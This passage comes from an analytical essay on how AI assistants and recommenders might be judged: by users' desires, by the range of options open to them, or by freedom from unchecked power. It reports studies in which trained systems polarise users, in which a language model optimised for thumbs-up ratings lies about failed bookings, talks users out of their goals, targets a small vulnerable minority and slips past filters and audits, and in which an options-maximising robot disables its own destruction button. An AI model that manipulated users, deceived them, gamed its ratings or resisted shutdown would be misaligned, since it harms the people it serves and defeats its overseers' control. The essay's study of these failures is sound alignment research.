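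Measuring satisfaction by the user's initial desires works much better. By Mara's original four wants, opening the choir scores 75 percent and every other option scores 50, so the assistant can't raise its score by covertly narrowing her desires, and helping her give up videos doesn't lower it.

Judging a system by a person's initial desires causes problems when those desires change for good reasons. If a friend gets Mara interested in pottery over the summer, an assistant judged by her spring desires gets no credit for finding her a class. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, his initial desires favour the videos, so the best policy by this criterion is to keep showing them and, if he happens to recover, to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Measuring his desires again every few months won't necessarily fix it, because while he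 is locked in he will keep answering that he wants the videos.

Initial desires can also give a system a reason to change those desires. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. He never gets around to it, but his assistant could push him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and values every further step at −10. Judged by his initial desires, though, the poet's life is still the best one available, and no amount of misery lowers its score, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there.

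The criterion ties people slightly less to their current desires if it uses the desires they would have had without the system. The assistant then gets credit for finding Mara's pottery class if she would have discovered pottery anyway, but not if she would never have come across it alone. Yet many people use a recommender because they hope to discover such things. Derek is no better off, because without the assistant he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The operator also has to estimate what each user would have wanted without the system.

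Another option is to treat one set of desires as correct and judge everything by it. This might be what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, or what they want now, corrected for known biases. The system may behave well if the operator chooses the right set, but letting anyone make that choice brings back Berlin's worry about rulers who speak for people's "true" selves. And if the chosen desire is Derek's ambition, the assistant will still push him into a life he hates.

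A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because the first video brings a loss of 100 and the later ones don't count. If he is already converted, it does have reason to keep him that way. An assistant that plans one evening at a time would never write to the choir director, because the place comes up next week and the message brings no benefit tonight. It would also be bad at helping Mara give up videos, since she would enjoy the clip at the top of the list most this evening. Showing her the top clip every night could narrow her interests, even if the assistant didn't plan to do that.

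A ban on influence is the only one of the eight rules that directly forbids covert narrowing, but it also forbids requested narrowing. It would rule out most of what a teacher or therapist does, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it permits is to do nothing. Even the choir might not be allowed, because although joining it leaves Mara's desires unchanged in the simplified example, real people who join choirs tend to want to sing more.

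Carroll and colleagues designed the last rule, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), to allow influence that is clearly good. A policy passes if every version of the person that could come about prefers it to inaction, or at least doesn't mind it. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This works well in Mara's case, because the versions of her who want to sing prefer that the assistant open the choir, and the version who wants only running and videos doesn't mind.

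Every version of the user can veto a policy, including versions that would exist only because the system created them. For Bob, only inaction passes, because his natural self rates every other policy lower. A smoker who asks for help quitting could run into the same problem if the version of her who cares most about the next cigarette rates the help below being left alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, the operator might ask whether to build the system at all. That is a fair question about conspiracy videos, but it is an odd one when a smoker has asked for help quitting.

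The paper concludes that each of the eight rules either leaves room for undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. The examples are tiny, and they prove that each rule can fail without showing how often it would. The possibility of failure still matters to an operator, because a system trained on the rule will search for policies that exploit it. The paper also acknowledges that its reward functions can't explicitly express higher-order desires, so the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving has to enter indirectly, through the value she puts on particular actions.

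Kanwal and Tran respond by giving up preference satisfaction as the main target. They want operators to govern how a person's preferences change over time, so that the change is coherent, well informed, free from manipulation, and acceptable to her on reflection. The change should also leave her able to act when the future is uncertain. These aims go well beyond whether she gets what she wants, because they also concern her options and how her desires form.

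### Simulated recommenders

Theorem 1 concerns the best possible policy, which a real training algorithm may never find. Researchers have mostly tested this on simulated users, whose preferences they know exactly and whom they can manipulate without harming anyone.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) modelled each user's preference as a direction on a circle, with content spread around it. All users began near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the recommender offered a selection, the user picked something, and the user's preference drifted towards preferences that promised more enjoyment from the content on offer. Users' choices were less random around 80 and 270 degrees, which made preferences there easier to serve, so a recommender could get more engagement from users whose preferences had moved there.

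They then trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the whole sequence. They also trained a penalised version of each, whose score gave equal weight to the user's current preferences, her initial ones, and the ones she would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. In terms of the eight rules, this score mixes current, initial and unassisted desires. The table shows the average total value of the items that users picked, judged by each set of preferences.

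| Preferences used to judge | One-step | Long-horizon | One-step, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

An operator who saw only the first row would choose the unpenalised long-horizon system, which beats the one-step system by 31 percent. But the second row shows that it scored about zero on users' initial preferences. It had driven most users to one region of the circle and was serving them well there. The one-step system had pushed them in the same direction, but less far. Penalising the long-horizon system lowered its score on current preferences by 30 percent and raised its score on initial preferences to 6.21.

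A system trained on three measures should do well on all three, so the more useful finding is that the method also worked without direct access to users' preferences. When the researchers trained on a model of users learned only from past selections and choices, as a real operator would have to, the penalised system still scored far higher than the unpenalised one on the sum of the three measures, by 15.52 to 3.36. However, the learned model overestimated the value of the unpenalised system's recommendations as judged by users' initial preferences, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08.

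In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) built a political version. Their recommender showed a user thirty articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. One of the five kinds of user, for example, was strongly left-wing and started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75 percent chance. The researchers based this effect on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, though they simplified it heavily.

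The recommender learned to use roughly the first quarter of the sequence to identify the user's political side. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. For the rest of the sequence, when these users had become more partisan, it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not polarise centrists, since doing so offered no benefit. The strategy also worked on types of user that were absent from training.

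A rough calculation shows the incentive to polarise. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40 percent click rate would get about 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the 75 percent limit, those eight would get about 1 click and the other 22 articles about 16, for a total of about 17. The actual advantage was small, however. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got similar totals. In this simulation an operator could have avoided a deliberate polarising strategy while losing few clicks, but repeated training kept producing one.

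In both experiments, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change, and chose rules under which the system could benefit from changing users. The results show that ordinary training methods find such an incentive when it exists, but not how often it exists on real platforms. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a later simulation study of recommender feedback loops, expresses the same reservation about simulations in general.

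More recent simulations replace the hand-written rules with language models that play the users. In *SimUSER* (2025), fifty of these simulated users browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror, then rated 500 randomly chosen films. After more than about twenty pages of browsing, they tended to rate action and horror films higher, and very different genres lower. This drift wasn't programmed in directly, but the language model was trained on a great deal of text about how people behave and may be reproducing a familiar story about film fans. The result is therefore only weak evidence about real users.

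### Language models trained on ratings

A recommender only chooses what to show, but an assistant can also argue, flatter and lie. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained to get good ratings from users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the model in rounds, each using conversations with its latest version.

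They used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style talks, users wanted approval for things like drug use or violence, and the model learned to give it.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree with any opinion, however extreme.
- When a user asked for a booking and the booking tool failed, it learned to claim success or to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking about the weather in New York.

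The last trick is the purest example of covert narrowing, because the assistant can't supply what the user wants and so tries to change what the user wants. It did this more after the researchers had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, discard harmful conversations before each round of training. This filter stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, which GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising as harm. An operator who penalises false claims of success but leaves the satisfaction score in place may therefore get more narrowing than before.

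Other safeguards did little better. Mixing in conventional safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75 percent of the training data. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, but those tests often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning didn't help much either, because the model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

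In a further experiment, only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to identify these users from the information it had about them and gave them harmful advice, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. An audit that averages over users could easily miss this. Such targeting also makes user ratings riskier than ratings from paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it but may have a lot about Mara.

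All of this happened in conversations of one or two turns, which counts against the hope that a short horizon will keep an assistant honest. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't specific to Llama.

The experiments had no real users, which is an obvious weakness. Williams and colleagues point out that the targeting result needs only a small minority of users who reward bad advice, and it is easy to believe that such a minority exists. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a paper on language models that compete for simulated audiences, raises the possibility that real people would respond differently, because they know things from outside the conversation and can punish a model for making things up. That should help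 against a fake booking, which a traveller will discover by the time she reaches the airport. It should help much less against a model that talks her out of the trip, because there is no fake booking for her to discover.

Evidence from commercial development supports the simulation results. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o is one case, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving engaging chat models in production, reports another. Its developers trained models to predict which answers would earn a thumbs up, but found them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give the thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, and to skip it when the assistant asked a useful clarifying question. After a failed experiment, the developers kept the predictors only as additional scores for ranking candidate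 answers. This weakens the incentive to earn a thumbs up, but doesn't remove it if the top-ranked answers go back into training.

### Whether satisfying preferences justifies a recommender

The problems so far concern what a system does with a satisfaction score. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question why anyone should want a high score. In the standard account in recommender research, they say, a system estimates what users prefer and uses the estimate to recommend things that are good for them. This account justifies recommenders by their effect on welfare, and measures welfare by preference satisfaction. They call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that the field has no coherent explanation of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that decades of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.

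To conclude from the log that another midnight video was good for Mara, an operator following the standard story must make two assumptions. The first is that she watched it because she preferred it, and the second is that getting what she preferred made her better off. Mara denied the second when she asked for help, and she may doubt the first. A prediction of her next click can be extremely accurate without supporting either assumption.

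The argument is about welfare, not freedom, so an operator could accept it and still hold that people are free when they get what they want. But if satisfied preferences are poor evidence of welfare, an operator whose assistant has narrowed Mara's desires can't admit that she is less free and then use her increased satisfaction to show that she is better off.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, makes a serious case for serving each person's own preferences, arguing that the alternative is usually to serve somebody else's. A model trained on averaged ratings suits an average user who may not exist. If 60 percent of raters like blunt answers and 40 percent like careful ones, everyone gets blunt answers. The raters are also disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking, so training on their ratings imposes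 their norms on everybody else. Learning each person's preferences respects her right to decide what she wants. On one benchmark, personalised models also did 15 to 30 percent better than models without personalisation.

Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their values and help a system manipulate them. She proposes personalising within limits, with safety rules that apply to everyone. Such rules can stop an assistant from encouraging drug use. It's harder to see how they would stop it from mentioning Spanish to Mara less often, since that breaks no general safety rule. The knowledge that lets the assistant serve Mara's unusual tastes would also help it identify which ones it could most easily talk her out of.

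Khosrowi and Beck outline a research programme to give recommenders a sounder basis in the theory of welfare, and don't propose to scrap them either. *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) similarly argues that developers should explicitly aim at social welfare instead of predictive accuracy. Better theory might explain why the midnight clip did Mara no good. But it wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to narrow her desires, because any measure of welfare that still relies on her current desires can go up when those desires shrink.

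Desire satisfaction is probably most defensible as a criterion when used modestly. When Mara asks for a recording of a particular sonata, finding it is better than not finding it, and an assistant that ignored her request in favour of a theory of her good would be insufferable. Her desires are the best guide to what she would like help with, and they are usually stable enough to rely on over a single evening. For longer periods, an operator can judge the assistant by desires that she stated before it had a chance to affect them. This removes the direct reward for narrowing her desires but creates some lock-in. The operator can reduce that by asking her again from time to time, although the assistant will have had another few months to influence her answer each time.

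## Using the range of open options as the criterion

The opportunity-set conception leaves Mara's desires out of the score, and the simplest way to apply it is to count her open options. Researchers often take the base-2 logarithm of the count, which gives a result in bits. Two options score 1 bit, four score 2, and a single option scores 0 because it leaves her nothing to choose.

| Action | What is then open to her | Count | Bits |
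|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Running, videos | 2 | 1 |
| Open the choir | Choir, running, videos | 3 | 1.58 |
| Covertly end her interest in choir and Spanish | Running, videos | 2 | 1 |
| Help her stop wanting videos, at her request | Running, videos | 2 | 1 |

When the assistant is scored by the range of options open to Mara, it gains 0.58 bits by getting her into the choir and nothing by ending her interest in singing and Spanish. Helping her stop wanting videos scores the same as ignoring her. This criterion therefore doesn't reward covertly narrowing her desires, and it permits narrowing them at her request. Judging the assistant by Mara's initial desires gave the same two results, but counting open options doesn't require a record of those desires and can't lock her into them.

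The criterion also fails to penalize an assistant for covertly narrowing what a user wants. An assistant that wears down Mara's interest in singing scores as well as one that leaves her alone, because singing remains open to her in both cases.

### Three conditions that lead to counting

Few people believe that freedom is just a number of options, but it takes surprisingly little to end up with that view. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) considered how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and showed that three plausible conditions leave counting as the only possible ranking:

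1. All sets with just one option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Mara's options can illustrate the proof. By condition 1, having only running as an option ties with having only the choir. By condition 3, the tie remains when videos are added to both sets, so {running, videos} ties with {choir, videos}. In the same way, videos alone tie with Spanish alone, and adding the choir to both shows that {choir, videos} ties with {choir, Spanish}. Therefore {running, videos} ties with {choir, Spanish}, although the two sets share no options. The same steps work for any other pairs.

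Under condition 2, {running, videos} beats {running}. Adding the choir to both sets preserves this ranking, so {running, videos, choir} beats {running, choir}, which ties with every other pair. Any three options therefore beat any two. Repeating these steps for larger sets shows that only the number of options matters.

Pattanaik and Xu call the counting principle "naive", and many people read their proof as a reason to reject one of the conditions. Condition 3 looks weakest when options resemble each other. Suppose one person can only sing in a choir and another can only watch a certain comedy clip, so they tie in freedom. Now give both a second clip almost identical to the first. Under Condition 3 they still tie, although one can choose between singing and comedy and the other can only choose between two nearly identical clips.

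A more cautious rule, which Foster (2010) describes in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* as the most basic way to rank sets, is that one set offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains everything in the other. This rule can rank all four of the assistant's actions, because the choir adds an option and the other actions change nothing. But it gives no ranking if the choir opens on the same day that the running track closes, so an operator who wants a score for every situation needs more than this rule.

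### How good the options are

The economist Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores their value. By that measure, someone who must choose among three dreadful jobs is as free as someone who can choose among three excellent ones. Sen thought that how free a person is depends partly on how good her options are, and he defined capabilities as people's real freedoms to achieve the things they value and have reason to value.

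The traditional method in economics goes to the other extreme and values a set by its best option. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this method, she is equally well off whether engineering is the only career open to her or she picks it from a long list of good ones. Between the two extremes, economists have combined the number of options with their quality in many ways, most of which use the person's own preferences to judge quality.

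Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, shows that if we measure freedom by how many of a person's favourite options are open, adapting to a restriction can cancel the measured loss of freedom. Suppose a man prefers being a doctor to being a farmer, and then a new government bans medical education. The ban reduces his measured freedom from one to zero. But if he adapts and comes to prefer farming, his favourite option is open again and his measured freedom returns to one.

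The same thing happens with Mara if the operator weights each option by its share of her current desires. Ending her interest in the choir and Spanish moves all the weight onto running and videos, which are already open. The four actions in the table score 50, 75, 100 and 33 percent, the same as under desire satisfaction. An operator who adds this weighting to make a crude count more sensible therefore returns to the criterion that rewards narrowing her desires.

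Costella argues that a ranking can use people's actual preferences without this result if it uses them for a different purpose. On this view, freedom is valuable partly because choosing lets people express themselves, and a choice expresses something only if there were meaningfully different alternatives to turn down. After the ban, a man who farms is no longer turning down medicine, so he has lost something even if he now likes farming better. This explains well what the ban took from him, but it might not protect Mara, because what her choices express depends on what she cares about, and the assistant may be able to change that too.

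### What a reasonable person might want

Another reply is to weight options by the preferences someone could reasonably have, whether or not this person has them. It is reasonable to want medicine, so losing it reduces the man's freedom however he feels about farming. In Mara's case, any fixed weights remove the assistant's incentive to narrow her desires, because changing her desires doesn't change the weights.

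The weights are hard to find. Costella divides the proposals into two kinds. Some define reasonable preferences by their content, for instance as those held by a certain share of society or by people in the person's social group. No definition of this kind is widely accepted. The philosopher Constanze Binder instead starts from the person's own deeper values or identities, and treats a preference as reasonable if it can be derived from them. This gives Mara more say, and deep values are probably harder for an assistant to shift than a preference about tonight. But it assumes that she knows how the options rank under each of her values and that somebody can learn this from her.

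Weighting options by a survey of what people want would be the easiest version for an operator to implement, but a popular assistant can influence the survey. Suppose everybody starts with Mara's four equal wants, 60 percent of the people surveyed use the assistant, and it ends all of its users' interest in choirs and Spanish. The combined weight of running and videos rises from 50 percent to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 percent. Every user's score goes up, even the score of a user who still longs to sing. The operator can prevent this by fixing the weights before launch or by surveying people who don't use the assistant. Either way, the favourite option of someone with unusual tastes, such as a keen bell-ringer, will hardly count.

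Another approach is to account for uncertainty about exactly what a person will want. Foster describes Jill as undecided between engineering and teaching, which makes it valuable to keep both open. The economist Kenneth Arrow turned this idea into a score by assigning a probability to each preference a person might have, then averaging the value of the best available option across those preferences. If every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, the score can reduce to the number of options.

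The operator has to prevent the assistant from changing how likely a user is to want each option. Suppose Mara is equally likely to want to sing or run on Friday, but only running is open to her. If being able to do what she wants is worth 1 and being unable to is worth 0, her average is 0.5. The assistant can raise it to 1 by opening the choir to her or by making sure that she never wants to sing.

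### Measuring control

Researchers in robotics and machine learning came to options by another route. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment, which captures how much control an agent has over what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is the state of the world that follows, and I is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much an observer can learn about the action from the outcome. If Mara's choice reliably decides whether she ends up at the track or on the sofa, anyone who sees where she is can tell what she chose, but if a coin toss decides, they can't learn anything about her choice from her location. The maximum is over all the ways she could choose her actions, so it depends on what she could do and not on her habits. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, a term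 for how much information a noisy line can carry.

When each action leads reliably to a particular outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Mara's scores are again 1, 1.58, 1 and 1. The measure improves on a plain count by ignoring exact duplicates. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that can open several doors for a person. Opening a second door into the same room doesn't empower her, and neither does opening one too small for her to walk through.

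Du and colleagues trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without guessing her goal. In one test, blocks surrounded a simulated human in a grid, and the assistant could move them. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from a large set of candidates got the human to it in 50 percent of trials, partly because it sometimes pushed a block onto the goal square. The empowering assistant succeeded every time. But when the goal-inferring assistant had a short list that included the true goal, it also always succeeded, and the human arrived in about half as many steps as with the empowering assistant.

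Du and colleagues also had 20 people land a simulated spacecraft with a computer copilot sharing the controls. Because empowerment was too slow to calculate during play, they used a rough substitute, the spread of positions that the craft reached in ten random continuations. Adding this to the copilot's reward raised successful landings from 17 to 33 percent. But when they gave it too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere and a landed one can't, so a copilot rewarded mostly for keeping options open is rewarded for preventing a landing.

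*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) points out the same risk outside games. A couple who have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, so an assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them from having one. People often give up options to get something they care about, but a simple count of options treats each one given up as a loss.

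### From capacity to actual behaviour

Myers and colleagues made empowerment easier to estimate by dropping the maximum. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between what a person actually does and what happens later, summed over time with later steps counting less. They trained a neural network to estimate which future states tend to follow which actions, and rewarded the assistant when the person's actions strongly affected the future. In a simulated kitchen with a narrow passage, a simulated cook paired with their assistant scored 91, compared with 69 when paired with a random assistant, 39 with one that inferred the cook's goals, and 5 with one using Du and colleagues' method.

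Dropping the maximum matters for narrowing because the score now depends on Mara's habits. If each action reliably has its own outcome, effective empowerment for a single evening measures only how unpredictable her choice is. Splitting her evenings equally between running and videos gives 1 bit. If the assistant gets her to watch videos nine evenings in ten, the score falls to 0.47 bits, which penalizes the covert narrowing. But the score also falls to 0.47 bits if she asks for help giving up videos and then goes running nine evenings in ten. Someone who happily sings every night scores zero, however many other options they have.

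Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of success at what people want. But this guarantee holds for the average over goals spread evenly across everything that could happen, while a real person cares about a small and uneven part of that range.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues adapted the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Their assistant writes the predictable parts and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. To train it, they cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the text that followed was. They trained the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. The programs were written by people or models, and the training used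 no user ratings.

Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight percent said they would rather use this assistant. They accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333. In tests with a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 percent over a conventionally trained assistant. All of these tests used competitive programming puzzles, where most people have the same goal of passing the tests.

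An evening assistant built this way might fill in the choir's registration form and leave Mara to decide whether to join. This is attractive, and because the training data are fixed in advance, the method doesn't reward the assistant for making her more predictable. But what the assistant does still depends on how predictable she is. If she watches clips every weekday for three months, the model will predict that choice as easily as the end of a line of code, and the assistant may start the first clip without asking.

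### Power over possible goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, offer the most fully developed version of the options criterion. They keep goals in the formula, but consider every goal that a person might have and not just those she has now. For each possible goal g, let C(g) be the chance that she would attain it if she had it, reduced a little for each step it takes. Then her power is

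power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where Σ adds up over all possible goals and the exponent ζ is greater than 1. If she can attain any of k goals for certain and immediately, her power is log₂ k, as in the plain count.

The exponent makes reliable options worth more. Suppose Mara can choose between two certain outcomes. Each has C = 1, so her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, there are four goals, and she has a 50 percent chance of attaining whichever she picks. With an exponent of 1, the sum would be 4 × 0.5 = 2, and her power would still be 1 bit. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and her power is 0. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. Someone who fully controls which of k outcomes occurs then has log₂ k bits, and someone who leaves it to pure chance because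 they have no control has −log₂ k.

They derive this formula from conditions much like those of Pattanaik and Xu. The measure must treat all goals alike, an equal change to two situations must not affect their ranking, and adding a goal she can't attain must make no difference. They also require that if someone faces two unrelated choices, her total power is the sum of her power in each, which is why the formula has a logarithm. The condition that all goals count alike keeps her current desires out of the measure, and it is the one Sen would reject.

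C(g) is the chance that she would actually succeed, given what she knows and the mistakes she makes. This has some sensible consequences. Heitzig and Potham calculate the best length for a menu when a person chooses imperfectly. If β measures how reliably she picks what she wants, the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and an exponent of 2, the user has the most power when the menu has about six options. A menu of 100 would give her about −1 bit of power, less than a single option would, because she would usually pick the wrong one. A system that maximised channel capacity would offer her all 100.

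Taking mistakes into account also helps with requests to close an option. Suppose Mara wants a lock on the videos, like the screen-time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. If the assistant blocks the videos for good, a plain count falls from 1 bit to 0. But suppose that without a lock she has only a 30 percent chance of being asleep by eleven on nights when that is her goal. If we count only this goal and watching late-night videos, her power is log₂(1 + 0.3²) = 0.12 bits. If she can decide each morning whether to set the lock, she can attain either goal for certain, and her power rises to 1 bit. A permanent block would lower it to 0, so the criterion would favour a lock that she can choose not to use.

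For an operator with many users, Heitzig and Potham combine individual power in a way that gives the most weight to the people with the least power. An earlier version, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), has a setting under which no gain to one person who already has a choice can make up for taking away another person's last choice between two things. Averaging power across users would not protect a small minority in this way, like the one Williams and colleagues' model targeted.

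In a small experiment in the 2025 paper, a simulated human stood in a grid behind a locked door, and the robot's model treated every open square as a place the human might want to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the human was going.

A system trained to increase people's options also has an incentive to avoid permanent shutdown. In the 2026 paper's analysis, the robot usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently remove the options it provides. An evening assistant trained this way might make itself hard to delete because doing so would improve its score.

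### Influence on goals

Heitzig and Potham let people's goals change over time, but they don't analyse an AI that changes them. Their formula gives the AI no direct reason to change goals, because it sums over the same possible goals whatever Mara currently wants. They do find that the AI might mislead people if they would attain more of their goals by being wrong about one another. For example, it might tell each member of a struggling choir that everybody else is coming to rehearsal, so that everybody comes. They suggest a penalty for false beliefs about how others will behave.

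They also suggest a compromise between serving all possible goals and serving a person's actual ones. The system would start knowing nothing about her goals, learn about them from her behaviour, and give more weight to those she seems to have. This would make it more useful, since most people have no interest in most of what they could do. The table shows how the actions score in Mara's case when the weight on each goal is partly equal and partly based on her current desires. Each score is the weighted share of goals that she can attain for certain. Taking the logarithm of the scores would not change the ranking.

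| Action | All goals equal | Half and half | Current desires only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Open the choir | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Covertly end her interest in choir and Spanish | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Help her stop wanting videos, at her request | 50% | 42% | 33% |

Giving any weight to her current desires gives the assistant some incentive to narrow them and some penalty for the help she asked for. Once that weight passes one half, the assistant scores higher by ending her interest in the choir and Spanish than by getting her into the choir. An operator can limit the damage by learning her goals slowly, or by learning them only from a period before the assistant could affect them. If the operator learns them continuously from her behaviour with the assistant, it can't expect this protection to last.

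### Near-duplicates

Counting options also gives an operator an incentive to add trivial ones. If the assistant adds 1,000 comedy clips and each one counts as a separate option, Mara goes from 2 options to 1,002, or from 1 bit to nearly 10. Opening the choir after that would add only 0.0014 bits. Channel capacity doesn't solve this, because each clip leads to a slightly different evening. Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem for goals, some of which come in many more variations than others. One of their remedies is to make every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But somebody still has to decide how finely the model distinguishes states, and a model that distinguishes every clip but treats all choirs as the same will favour clips.

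The obvious fix, grouping similar options and counting the groups, requires deciding which differences matter, and that is hard to do without referring to what people care about. For example, two recordings of the same sonata are interchangeable to most people but completely different to a cellist.

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees raise a wider version of this worry. They argue that definitions of freedom that exclude preferences entirely avoid Berlin's problem but have counterintuitive results of their own. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend such definitions, have disputed this. For an operator, I think whether a definition uses preferences matters less than whose preferences it uses and when they were recorded. A grouping based on what cellists in general can tell apart still depends on preferences, but it stays the same when Mara loses interest in the cello.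 If the assistant instead updated the grouping from her latest behaviour, it would merge all sonatas into one option as soon as she stopped noticing the difference.

### Options that nobody notices

A plain count of open options includes those that are useless in practice. It would count the choir fully even if the assistant listed its reopened sign-up on the ninth page of a menu. Heitzig and Potham's measure does better because it depends on whether Mara would find the choir if she wanted to sing. Suppose the choir, running and videos are all open to her, and hiding the sign-up cuts her chance of finding it from 100 to 40 percent. Her power falls from log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to log₂(1 + 1 + 0.4²) = 1.11 bits, so the assistant has a reason to tell her about the sign-up.

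This catches one common way of covertly narrowing options, which is to stop mentioning them. But it only works for options she could otherwise take up. The Spanish class is full whether or not she knows about it, so the assistant doesn't reduce her open options this spring by calling it "the one that's always full" until she gives up on it.

The measure also requires a model of how Mara behaves when she wants something, and the operator supplies that model. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models. For example, a model that assumes users read all nine pages would give the hidden choir the full score. Anyone who relies on the score therefore has to test the model against what real users find.

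### Steering among options that stay open

The hardest case for this criterion is an assistant that hides nothing. Every evening it lists the choir, running and videos side by side, but it describes the videos a little more warmly and reminds Mara how tired she looked the last time she went out. By June she only watches videos. All three options are still open, and she could sing if she wanted to, so her score hasn't changed. The measure is based on what she could attain if she wanted it, which protects it against adaptation but also prevents it from detecting a change in what she wants.

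Foster treats process and opportunity as separate aspects of freedom. When a village chieftain pressures Jill into preferring teaching, Foster classes this as a fault in the process of choosing, then measures opportunity on the assumption that the process was fair. The opportunity measure is therefore not designed to reflect the chieftain's pressure. Defenders of the conception can reasonably reply that somebody who talks you out of singing has wronged you in some other way and left your freedom intact. But an operator who adopts the criterion to protect users from such influence would not get that protection.

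In practice an operator would probably combine options with satisfaction, much as Du and colleagues added empowerment to an existing reward. Suppose the score is Mara's share of satisfied desires plus her open options in bits. Doing nothing scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, covert narrowing scores 1 + 1 = 2, and opening the choir scores 0.75 + 1.58 = 2.33. Opening the choir now scores higher than covert narrowing, which is an improvement. But the assistant can score even higher by opening the choir and also talking her out of Spanish, which gives 1 + 1.58 = 2.58. Ending her interest in something she can't have raises the satisfaction part of the score, however much weight the operator gives to options.

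Using options as a limit instead of a bonus doesn't change this. Heitzig and Potham mention that a system could pursue some other aim as long as people's long-term power doesn't fall. Such a rule would stop an evening assistant from cancelling Mara's place in the choir. If the operator's model of her is accurate, it would also stop the assistant from hiding the sign-up page. But it would let the assistant talk her out of Spanish, because the class was already full.

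## Using freedom from unchecked power as the criterion

Suppose the operator promises that the assistant will never talk Mara out of Spanish or anything else. The operator keeps the promise all spring but could drop it in the autumn without asking anyone. A count of her satisfied desires or open options describes her current situation but not who has the power to change it. The non-domination conception is about that power, and Pettit supports this conception with a companion to his argument about the contented prisoner.

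### The ingratiation argument

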